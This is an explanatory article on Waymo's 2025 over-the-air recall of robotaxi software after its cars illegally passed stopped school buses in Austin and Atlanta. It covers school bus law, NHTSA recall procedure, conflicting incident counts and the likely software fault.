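# Waymo's 2025 software recall for robotaxis passing stopped school buses

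## Driverless cars, school bus signals and vehicle recalls

In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the driving software of 3,067 vehicles in the United States because the vehicles could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo sent out corrected software over the air, without returning any car to a workshop, and every affected vehicle had it by November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle defects, announced the recall on December 11. Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the update, and NHTSA later opened a review of whether the recall had been adequate.

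### Waymo's cars

Waymo sells rides in cars with no one at the wheel. In Austin and Atlanta, where the incidents that led to the recall happened, passengers order these rides through the ride-hailing app Uber. In late 2025 the fleet consisted mainly of Jaguar I-Pace electric cars with Waymo's 5th Generation automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car. Waymo classes this system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines a Level 4 system as one that, within set areas or conditions, does all the driving without a person ready to take over and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails.

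Waymo's ADS passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to an NHTSA document that Government Technology quoted. A fleet that drives this much will routinely meet stopped school buses. The cars share software, which Waymo replaces from time to time with a new dated release. A fault in a release is present in every car that runs it, whereas a bad batch of brake hoses may affect only some cars. Waymo has since put a 6th Generation ADS on the road too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on a recall over flooded roads, covered both the 5th and 6th generations, but the school bus recall covers only the 5th.

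Driverless vehicles sometimes receive information or advice from a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. For instance, the person may answer a prompt about whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with active signals. The ADS still does all the driving, but a wrong answer can lead the car to do the wrong thing.

### What happens at a school bus stop

As a school bus nears a stop, its driver flips a switch and amber lamps high on the front and rear begin to flash. When the driver opens the entrance door, the amber lamps go off and red ones come on automatically. NHTSA described this mechanism in the Federal Register (2018) when it turned down a petition to put the red lamps on a timer instead. The agency wanted to keep the red lamps linked to the door so that they signal only that children are getting on or off.

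The stop arm extends when the red lamps turn on. The federal rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*, requires the arm to be a red octagon at least 450 millimeters across, with the word STOP in white, on the left side of the bus. It must be reflective, have flashing red lamps, or both. The bus driver can override the arm to keep it folded, but a warning then sounds in the cab. A bus may have a second arm farther back, as some of Austin's do.

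Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front. The Illinois Compiled Statutes, for example, require newer buses to have one that swings out when the bus stops and opens its doors. Unlike the stop arm, which signals motorists, the crossing control arm makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for its driver to see them. The driver may not see a child close to the bumper, which is why Texas also requires a mirror that shows the area directly in front.

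Georgia DDS, the state's licensing agency, instructs school bus drivers to stop with the front bumper at least ten feet from the waiting students, set the parking brake, and turn on the red lights once traffic is a safe distance away. NHTSA advises children who need to cross the street to make eye contact with the bus driver first and to cross at least ten feet in front of the bus, but eye contact does not protect them from a car passing on the other side of the bus.

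NHTSA advises motorists to slow down when a school bus flashes its amber lamps and stop when it flashes its red ones. They should then wait until the red lamps stop flashing, the stop arm folds back and the bus begins to move.

### Who has to stop

Every state forbids drivers to pass a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. States differ mainly on what counts as a divided road.

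Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching a school bus from either direction to stop before reaching it if it has stopped on the highway to pick up or let off a student and is showing its visual signal. They may go on when the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them through, or the signal ends. Any one of these is enough, so the statute is a little more lenient than NHTSA's advice to wait for everything. Another section of the code, *Additional Equipment Requirements for School Buses*, requires buses to have four alternately flashing red lamps as their signal, visible from 500 feet in normal sunlight. It permits stop arms but does not require them, although the federal standard does.

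As an exception, a driver on a highway with separate roadways need not stop for a bus on the other roadway. Texas defines separate roadways narrowly. They must be divided by a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly marked section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane does not count. East Oltorf Street in Austin, the scene of one of the later incidents, has two through lanes each way and a left-turn lane, so an oncoming car in the far lane must stop for a bus at the opposite curb, even with three lanes between them. A second exception covers controlled-access highways when the bus is stopped in a loading zone and pedestrians may not cross.

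A first offense in Texas carries a fine of $500 to $1,250, and a second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000. A driver who causes serious injury commits a more serious class of offense.

The Georgia Code's *Duty of driver of vehicle meeting or overtaking school bus* (2023) sets much the same rule. Traffic in both directions must stop and stay stopped until the bus moves or its signals are turned off. The exception for separate roadways applies only where a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier divides them. Georgia DDS (2023) adds that drivers should wait until all passengers have cleared the roadway.

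Georgia's penalties are heavier. Since July 2024, a driver ticketed by police and convicted faces a fine of at least $1,000, up to 12 months' confinement, or both. If a bus camera records the violation, the car's registered owner owes a $1,000 civil penalty. Camera-based penalties suit driverless cars better because they use the license plate to identify the owner and don't require an officer to find a driver.

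### When software is a safety defect

Traffic law treats each illegal pass of a school bus as a separate offense, while the test under federal vehicle safety law is whether the product has a defect that will cause trouble again.

The legal basis for software recalls is the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which covers vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment". In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the position that software and later updates to it count as equipment, and that the agency's powers over defects extend to fully self-driving cars. Some commenters on the draft doubted that the Act covered software. NHTSA replied that its authority was unequivocal, since Congress had defined equipment to include any system, part or component of a vehicle. The bulletin is guidance, not a binding rule, but Waymo's filings follow the same approach. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*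 (2025), the formal notice of the school bus recall, lists the defective component as "5th Generation ADS software" and its part number as "N/A".

A recall requires a defect that affects safety. NHTSA relies on court decisions from the 1970s and 1980s, under which a part has a defect if it fails a significant number of times in normal use. "Significant" means more than trivial, and the failures need not be a large share of the total. The courts also consider how severe the consequences of a failure can be and, where appropriate, how often comparable vehicles fail. The agency does not have to find the engineering cause, because the record of failures can be enough. Conversely, a known hazard in software is a defect even if it has not yet caused a failure on the road.

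A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. For a serious enough hazard, a very small number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable, even before anyone has been hurt. A driving system that passes stopped school buses can therefore have a safety defect even if it has never hit a child.

It is less settled how these tests apply to a machine that replaces the driver. The older cases compared one vehicle with its peers, but a robotaxi can also be compared with a human driver. Waymo had discussed the "comparative risk" of autonomous vehicles with NHTSA before an earlier recall, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

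### Why an over-the-air update counts as a recall

A recall is a legal process in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA, notifies owners and dealers, and provides a free remedy. The report is called a Part 573 report, after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. A recall does not have to involve a mechanic or take any vehicles off the road.

In 2021, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was under investigation after a dozen crashes into parked emergency vehicles in which 17 people were hurt and one died. In late September, Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reported that NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that any over-the-air update that mitigates an unreasonable safety risk needs a recall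 notice, and asked for the company's technical or legal grounds if it did not intend to file one.

Companies must report a dangerous fault within five working days so that a regulator can check which cars had it and whether the correction reached them all. If a company could correct the fault quietly, no one outside it would know these facts or even that the fault had existed.

Most carmakers still notify owners of a recall, even when a software update fixes the problem. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a Tesla recall over delayed rearview camera images, Tesla had already released the update but had yet to send letters to owners. Waymo can skip that step because it owns its cars. On May 12, 2025, it filed a recall report for 1,212 vehicles whose software had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It had finished updating the fleet more than four months earlier, on December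 26, 2024. The school bus recall followed the same pattern, but Waymo filed the report sooner after the repair.

### NHTSA and the NTSB

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation gathers complaints, manufacturers' data and news reports, and opens a formal investigation when they point to a possible defect. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that the agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 and needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers chose to issue recalls after informal discussions.

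A formal NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency works out how widespread a problem is and asks the manufacturer for records. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of Waymo and school buses, numbered PE25013, on October 17, 2025, in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A company that fails to answer the agency's questions promptly and fully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

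If the agency needs more information, it opens an engineering analysis, in which its staff may test components and inspect vehicles. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets a target of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis. It also lists the recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate.

After the analysis, NHTSA can send the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can make an initial decision that a defect exists, hold a public meeting, reach a final decision and order the recall. Companies tend to agree before the agency issues an order. In January 2021 NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla to recall cars whose touchscreens could fail, disabling the backup camera. Tesla refused, then agreed a month later, once the agency had begun preparing for a public hearing and a court case.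 Tesla still maintained that there was no safety threat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and other transport incidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It has much less power than NHTSA, which investigates whether a product has a defect that the manufacturer must remedy and can force the manufacturer to remedy it. The NTSB cannot fine a company, order a recall or make anyone adopt its recommendations. Its inquiry into the Austin incidents includes both Waymo and the Austin Independent School District as parties, and it can examine factors outside the car, such as the remote assistance agent's answer or the street layout.

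## The incidents in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. WXIA-TV, a local station, aired video of it that month, according to Michigan Public (2025). The footage led NHTSA to open its investigation and the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own recordings, which showed Waymo cars passing its buses too. By late November, Austin ISD had counted 19 cases and Atlanta's schools had counted six.

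### The Atlanta incident

In Atlanta, the car in effect turned left out of a side street by driving around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm out. According to the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, the car approached the right side of the bus, where students were getting off, from a side street perpendicular to the road. It stopped at first, then turned briefly right to avoid hitting the bus's right front end, left to pass in front of the bus, and farther left to drive down the road past its entire left side.

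This path took the car past the crossing control arm, near the students, and then past the stop arm on the other side. Any child crossing the road would have walked through the same area in front of the bus. NHTSA recorded no crash or injury.

A Waymo spokesperson said that the car had approached from an angle that hid the bus's flashing lights and stop sign, and that it drove slowly around the front of the bus and kept a safe distance from the children, according to Reuters' *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety* (2025). Waymo also said that the bus partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, according to TechInformed's *U.S. opens probe after Waymo driverless car passes stopped school bus*. NHTSA called the same place a side street.

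The layout of a school bus supports Waymo's explanation for the moment when the car first stopped. The stop arm is on the left, so the bus would have hidden it from a car on the right, and the red lamps are on the front and rear. But the car then crossed in front of the bus, where the front lamps faced it, and turned down the left side, where the stop arm was out. The poor angle may explain why the car set off, but it explains the rest of the maneuver less well.

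The car had two other clues from the start: students were getting off on its side of the bus, and the crossing control arm was out in front. Waymo did not immediately answer a question about whether the car could see the students or the arm, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*.

### Atlanta's other cases

Atlanta Public Schools reported six cases since May 2025 in which Waymo cars drove past school buses with their stop arms out, most recently on November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The newspaper obtained video of all six. At least three times, a car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus. In the other cases, the car slowed or briefly stopped, then drove on.

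The September 22 incident is one of the six, according to Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The outlet reported that the car passed the bus on the right, which conflicts with NHTSA's more detailed account.

Atlanta police mailed Waymo six notices of violation, which carry a $1,000 fine. Under a department policy that took effect in May, officers who see an autonomous vehicle commit a violation write a report instead of a ticket, because the city's courts cannot yet process traffic citations for these vehicles.

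The school system also told its bus drivers to make sure that a driverless car has come to a complete stop before they open the doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This reverses the usual order, because the red lights that require traffic to stop come on only when the door opens. The precaution does not protect children from a car that stops and then starts moving again, as the one on September 22 did.

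### How Austin found its cases

The Atlanta incident prompted Austin ISD to review its bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police department, told the station that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing them. The district learned of the violations, and how serious some were, only from the video.

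Austin ISD installed a camera system from the company BusPatrol on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The system automatically sends BusPatrol footage of any apparent violation. BusPatrol's staff forward only the cases they consider offenses under Texas law to the district's police, who make the final decision. If the police find a violation, the registered owner receives a citation by mail, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

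The district therefore already had a process that could ticket Waymo, but the company's violations did not stand out among those of other drivers. Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations amount to fewer than one for every 350 of those citations.

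The district had counted 12 violations when its senior counsel wrote to Waymo on October 29. On November 20, Austin ISD sent another letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which put the total at 19. The lawyers had learned of three of these only in the previous two days, although the latest of the 19 had happened on November 14. Any count from this system is therefore likely to miss the most recent violations.

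The 19 cases occurred between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district calculated an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to tell the district that it had updated its software to fix the problem. Austin ISD concluded that the updates were not working as intended and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school hours. But Waymo began sending out the hotfix on November 5 and finished on November 17, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

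### What the Austin videos show

KXAN, the Austin station whose report NewsNation carried, obtained the videos, which show cars breaking Texas law in several ways. Some did not stop for the bus. Others drove past the first of its two stop arms, then halted abruptly alongside the bus, short of the second. Others stopped briefly, then steered around the bus seconds later with the stop arm still out.

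Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Unlike at a stop sign, a driver who stops for a school bus may not go just because the way is clear.

Children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed. In the case the district singled out in its November 20 letter, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The car then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

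The letter gives no date or street for this case, but the case closely matches one that KXAN said happened on South First Street on November 14. In that incident, the car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane. On November 12, a camera in north Austin recorded another Waymo car passing a bus as students crossed the street.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that during the incidents its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle." That could be true of the South First Street incident, because the student had already left the car's lane. But the law requires more than this. A child who has crossed one lane may turn back for a dropped bag or a friend, and the stop arm is meant to hold traffic until the child is off the road. FOX 7 Austin also described several recordings in which cars kept accelerating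 past buses while students got on or off, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim that they proceeded "cautiously."

### Reconciling the counts

The totals for these incidents in news reports and official documents cover different periods, and Waymo's own figure includes only the citations it ties to the recalled fault.

| Count | Place | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
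| 12 | Austin | Start of school year to late October 2025 | Violations on bus cameras | NewsNation |
| 19 | Austin | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | Violations on bus cameras | FOX 7 Austin |
| 20 | Austin | August to early December 2025 | Violations on bus cameras | FOX 7 Austin |
| 6 | Atlanta | May to November 11, 2025 | Cases reported by the school system | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
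| 9 | Atlanta | May 2025 to late January 2026 | Violations recorded by the school system | Blad |
| 12 | Not stated | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Citations that Waymo ties to the recalled fault | Waymo |

In the twentieth Austin case, a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus on December 1, after every car had received the update, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine cases in Atlanta but gives no dates for the three additional ones.

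The Austin district and Waymo each gave a count of 12, but the match is a coincidence. The district counted all the violations it had found by late October, while Waymo counted citations that it connected with one software fault. Those citations date from September 25 to November 14, and the last came more than two weeks after the district's October letter.

Austin and Atlanta together had recorded 25 violations by November 14, so Waymo's figure of 12 citations leaves out at least 13 of them. Waymo did not explain the difference in its recall filing. Some of the missing violations may have happened before the faulty software was in wide use or had another cause. Others may have resulted from the fault but had not led to a citation that Waymo knew of. It is also unclear whether Waymo counted Atlanta's mailed notices of violation as citations.

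The true number of illegal passes is probably higher than any of these totals. Both districts' counts rely on stop-arm cameras, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) noted that not every school system has them. The school district in DeKalb County, where Waymo also operates, told the newspaper it had received no similar reports, and the Los Angeles district told Blad it had no documented incidents. These answers are weak evidence that nothing happened, because Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the passes that the buses' cameras recorded.

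When NHTSA opened the investigation, it had one incident on file but judged the likelihood of earlier similar ones to be "high," based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the fleet was driving each week. The totals up to the recall cover only the early part of the record, because most of the incidents NHTSA knew of a year later had occurred after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

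### Violations that the recalled fault may not explain

In its recall filing, Waymo blamed a change in its August 20, 2025 software release, which could make a car move because the software had determined that it was holding up the bus. The company deployed the release broadly in mid-September and said the behavior had appeared only with that release. But Atlanta's count goes back to May, before the release existed. If Waymo is right about when the fault began, the earlier incidents must have had at least one other cause.

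The Austin record is less clear on this point. It starts on August 19, about four weeks before the broad deployment, but the published totals do not date each violation. Some cars may also have run the new release before mid-September, so the fault could have caused even an early Austin violation.

Waymo's account suggests that its cars also passed stopped school buses before the fault, though at a lower rate. Its engineers found the problem in October while analyzing "increased rates" of events in which the cars passed buses with the stop arm out.

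The videos also cast doubt on Waymo's description of the fault, which it said affected cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a school bus and then went on too soon. Safety engineer Phil Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, written in January 2026, that in many of the incidents the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. He had later videos to draw on, but KXAN had already seen cars that failed to stop among the first 19 cases. Waymo's wording could cover a car that had barely begun to brake, but not one that never slowed.

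Waymo dated the first known event caused by the fault to September 22, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the two may be different events. In the event Waymo described, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this event through its own field monitoring and gave no location. According to NHTSA, the car in Atlanta stopped first, and the agency learned of that incident from the media. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said that the two are the same.

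Waymo's explanation for the October incident in Atlanta, that the car could not see the signals, also differs from the one in its recall filing. A car that has not seen the lights or the stop arm needs a better view of the bus or a better way of recognizing it. Under the recalled fault, a car could correctly begin yielding to the bus and still drive on. Both problems could have contributed to the Atlanta incident, but Waymo did not mention it when it gave NHTSA a history of the fault.

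NHTSA's investigation was broad enough to cover other causes. In its December 3 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for reports going back three years, long before the August release, of any alleged incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was loading or unloading passengers. The request also covered buses preparing to load or unload, such as those whose stop arms had just begun to extend.

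## The software fault

In its recall filing, Waymo traced the fault to what its software did after a car had begun yielding to a school bus. In a more guarded statement, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*, the company said that a software issue had contributed to the incidents, which leaves room for other causes.

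### Perceiving, predicting and planning

At a school bus stop, a driverless car must perceive the bus, including its flashing lamps and stop arm, predict what the bus, the children and the other cars will do next, and plan its own path and speed. A mistake in any of these tasks can lead the car to pass the stopped bus, and so can bad advice from a remote assistant. In one such case in January 2026, according to the NTSB, an assistant wrongly told a car that the bus ahead had no active signals.

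Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published in the same month as the recall, describes how its system divides this work. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and produces a list of objects and what they are. A second component, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane is physically clear.

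The first component is designed for speed. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter.

Both components feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and handles much of the planning. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides by the head of the company's machine learning platform, shows the decoder producing "driving actions" alongside "agent predictions", where "agents" are other road users. In this design, the same software estimates what a bus will do and proposes how the car should respond.

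Waymo's researchers have described one such model in detail. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, define forecasting as predicting the likely paths of other road users, and planning as predicting a path for the car itself, given its route and what the others are likely to do. Their model does both at once. It works like a language model that predicts the next word, except that each "word" is a small movement by a road user. If *S* is the scene and *A*ₜ is the set of movements at time step *t*, the model estimates

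p(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ | *S*) = p(*A*₁ | *S*) × p(*A*₂ | *A*₁, *S*) × … × p(*A*ₜ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₜ₋₁, *S*)

Each factor depends on the movements that every modeled road user has made so far. If the model predicts that a bus will creep forward in the next second, that affects the path it then predicts for the car. The model uses five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users.

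This is a research model, and Waymo has not said that it runs in the cars. Its inputs show why a school bus is difficult to predict. The model receives each road user's position, heading, speed and size, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but nothing about a school bus's lamps or stop arm. A bus that has stood still for more than five seconds appears in these inputs as a large stationary object, whether it is loading children, waiting in a queue or broken down. The system in the cars has more information, because its encoder also passes on what objects are and what they look like, but it still has to work out from the bus's signals why it has stopped.

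In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong prediction can be enough to spoil a driving model's plan. They experimented on research models, using driving data that Waymo had released but not Waymo's software. They trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal values, the model's prediction of where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In one case, the model mispredicted the path of a vehicle driving parallel to its own car, and its plan curved away from the straight course it should have kept. When the researchers changed the internal values to correct the prediction, the plan shifted back toward the straight course.

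Waymo's explanation of the school bus fault depends on the same link between prediction and planning. The experiments do not confirm it, because they were about where vehicles would go and did not include school bus stops.

### How a yielding car came to drive on

The fault in Waymo's filing unfolds in this order:

1. The car meets a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slows or stops.
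2. While it yields, the software also applies features meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
3. The software predicts what the vehicles around it intend to do, using a method that changed in the August 20, 2025 release.
4. Partly because of that prediction, the software determines that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
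5. The software puts clearing the way ahead of staying put, and the car drives on while the bus's signals are still active.

Waymo said the features that avoid blocking priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only when the August release changed the prediction method. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that a change in one part of a program breaks something that used to work, even though the part that now fails is unchanged.

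These features make sense in ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a public bus that is trying to pull out. The same response is wrong at a school bus with its stop arm out. Koopman, objecting to the filing, argued that the school bus will not move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so the car has no reason to clear a path for it. He added that the cars that stopped and then set off again generally did not appear to be moving out of the bus's way.

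The filing's mention of "another priority vehicle" could answer part of this objection. For example, the software might correctly determine that the robotaxi was holding up a public bus behind it. But on an undivided road the public bus would have to wait for the school bus too, so driving on would still be illegal and would not help the public bus.

The software therefore had to make two mistakes, determining that the car was in the way and treating that as more important than the stop signals. The new prediction method explains why the problem began when it did, but not why the software let any such determination outweigh a school bus's stop arm. The filing does not state how long the software had used that order of priority.

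By this account, the cars recognized the school buses, since they were already yielding to them. The cause was less clear in a fault Waymo described the following summer in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The first of these causes resembles the school bus fault, in which a reasonable aim also outweighed a more important one.

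All the recalled cars ran the affected software, so Waymo put the share with the defect at 100 percent. But the fault occurred only "in certain circumstances," which the filing does not list.

### A worked example

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a new prediction method can expose an old weakness. It does not use Waymo's code.

Suppose a planner at a stopped school bus can wait or pass, and picks the option with the lower expected penalty. Passing the bus while its stop arm is out always carries a penalty of 40 points. Waiting carries a penalty of 100 points if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and none otherwise. If *p* is the estimated chance that the car is blocking one, the expected penalty for waiting is 100 × *p*, so the planner will pass the bus whenever *p* is above 0.4.

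| Version of the software | Estimated chance of blocking | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | 0.1 | 10 | 40 | Wait |
| New prediction method | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | Pass |
| New prediction method, higher cost of passing | 0.6 | 60 | 1,000 | Wait |

The first two rows differ only in the estimate, and that difference reverses the choice. The weakness was there all along, because the planner penalized blocking a vehicle more than passing a school bus. As long as the predictions were good, *p* stayed low and the weakness did no harm.

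In the last row, the penalty for passing is 1,000 points. The penalty for waiting is at most 100, even if the software is certain that the car is blocking a bus, so no error in that prediction could make the car pass. Waymo's fix was broadly similar, in that it stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying put.

Such a fault can get through testing because predictions vary from one stop to the next. In the same example, suppose *p* exceeded 0.4 at one school bus stop in 1,000 with the old method and at one in 50 with the new one. Over 10,000 stops, the number of illegal passes would rise from about 10 to about 200. But if the company had tested the new release at only 20 stops, it would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no illegal passes.

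Waymo's real software may not contain a list of penalties like this one. Much of its planning comes from a model that has learned from examples, and such a model can spread the balance between two aims across many internal values. An engineer may then have to infer the balance from the car's behavior instead of reading it directly from the model.

### The checks that missed it

Before deploying new software, Waymo tests it in a simulator, where a separate AI system called the Critic looks for bad driving. Waymo says it releases an update only after its safety process confirms there is no unreasonable risk. The August release passed this process with the fault in it.

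On-road monitoring did better, detecting the September 22 event within about a week of the broad deployment, although Waymo linked that event to the fault only later.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a further check in the car, an onboard validation layer. This separate AI system compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks one of them. Driving past an extended stop arm clearly breaks traffic law, so the layer should have blocked the move if it covered this rule and worked as described.

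Waymo has not explained why the layer did not catch the mistake. The layer may not have checked school bus laws in the fall of 2025. In a December 2025 post, Waymo said only that the layer verifies the car's paths, and the post in which it mentioned traffic laws dates from August 2026. Or the layer may have covered the rule but made the same mistake as the driving software. According to Waymo, the World Decoder produces both the paths and the signals for validating them, so an error there could affect both.

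The same concern applies to testing. Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from one AI model and presents this as a strength, because improving the model helps all three. But all three could also share the model's blind spots. If the model misjudges what a stopped school bus is about to do, the simulator may produce unrealistic buses and the Critic may fail to flag a car that drives past one. Waymo acknowledges the general danger, writing that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework," but there is no public evidence that the simulator or the Critic failed in this way.

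Good average scores can also hide this sort of weakness. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, one model covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals in simulation, yet the models they studied often failed to predict the movements of the vehicles that mattered most until late in a near-collision. The researchers blamed part of the problem on driving data, most of which shows cars going straight with little happening around them. School bus stops are also a small part of ordinary driving, so a software release can raise the average score while making the car worse at handling them.

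### The assertive-driving explanation

Some outside experts suggested that the cause might be a broader change in how Waymo's cars drive. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) linked the incidents to the company's stated aim of making its cars "confidently assertive." Waymo's cars had a reputation for excessive caution, but observers had since seen them follow traffic rules less strictly. The article argued that a car that drives more like a person may also pick up people's dangerous habits. Waymo did not respond to The Verge's requests for comment.

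The recall filing does not mention assertiveness. The two accounts overlap a little, because a feature that makes a car move to avoid delaying others also makes it less passive. But Waymo said the feature existed before the fault. A general push for assertive driving might explain why the company wanted such a feature, or why the software gave it so much weight, but Waymo attributed the fault's timing to the new prediction method.

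Assertive tuning would explain some incidents better than the filing's account does, especially those in which a car passed a bus without slowing. A failure to detect the signals would do so too, and viewers cannot distinguish the two from video taken outside the car. The Verge's experts had no access to Waymo's software or internal records, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told The Verge she suspected that Waymo was moving from separate modules with explicit safety rules to end-to-end learning, in which one model learns from patterns in human driving to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. She said the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture." Koopman speculated along the same lines. He had long expected end-to-end systems to do well in normal driving but be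 hard to correct in rare situations.

Waymo says its system is not purely end-to-end. Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, said that such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But Thirumalai also said that Waymo had gradually shifted toward fewer, larger models. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and roads inside its system, but it can still train the whole system together, so that a correction at the output adjusts every component. Cummings was therefore right about the direction of the change, even if Waymo has not adopted a purely end-to-end design.

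Waymo has not said whether the new prediction method was part of that shift, so it is unclear whether the shift caused the fault. The fault described in the filing could also occur in a traditional system with separate modules, without end-to-end learning, if engineers replaced the prediction module but left an old rule about priority vehicles in place.

Perception errors may also have played a larger part than the filing suggests. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with Austin ISD to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, The Verge reported. Such data would be more useful for helping a car recognize a school bus's signals than for fixing a car that had recognized them and driven on for another reason.

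### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank on the standard recall form. It explained the cause under the description of the defect instead, but omitted most of what an outside engineer would need to check the explanation. Waymo has not identified the prediction model or said whether the change was to the model's design, its training data or the way the rest of the software used its output. It has not said how the software determines that a car is blocking another vehicle, or how often it wrongly did so at school buses. It also has not published the tests that the August release passed, or said whether they included a school bus that stayed stopped with its signals on.

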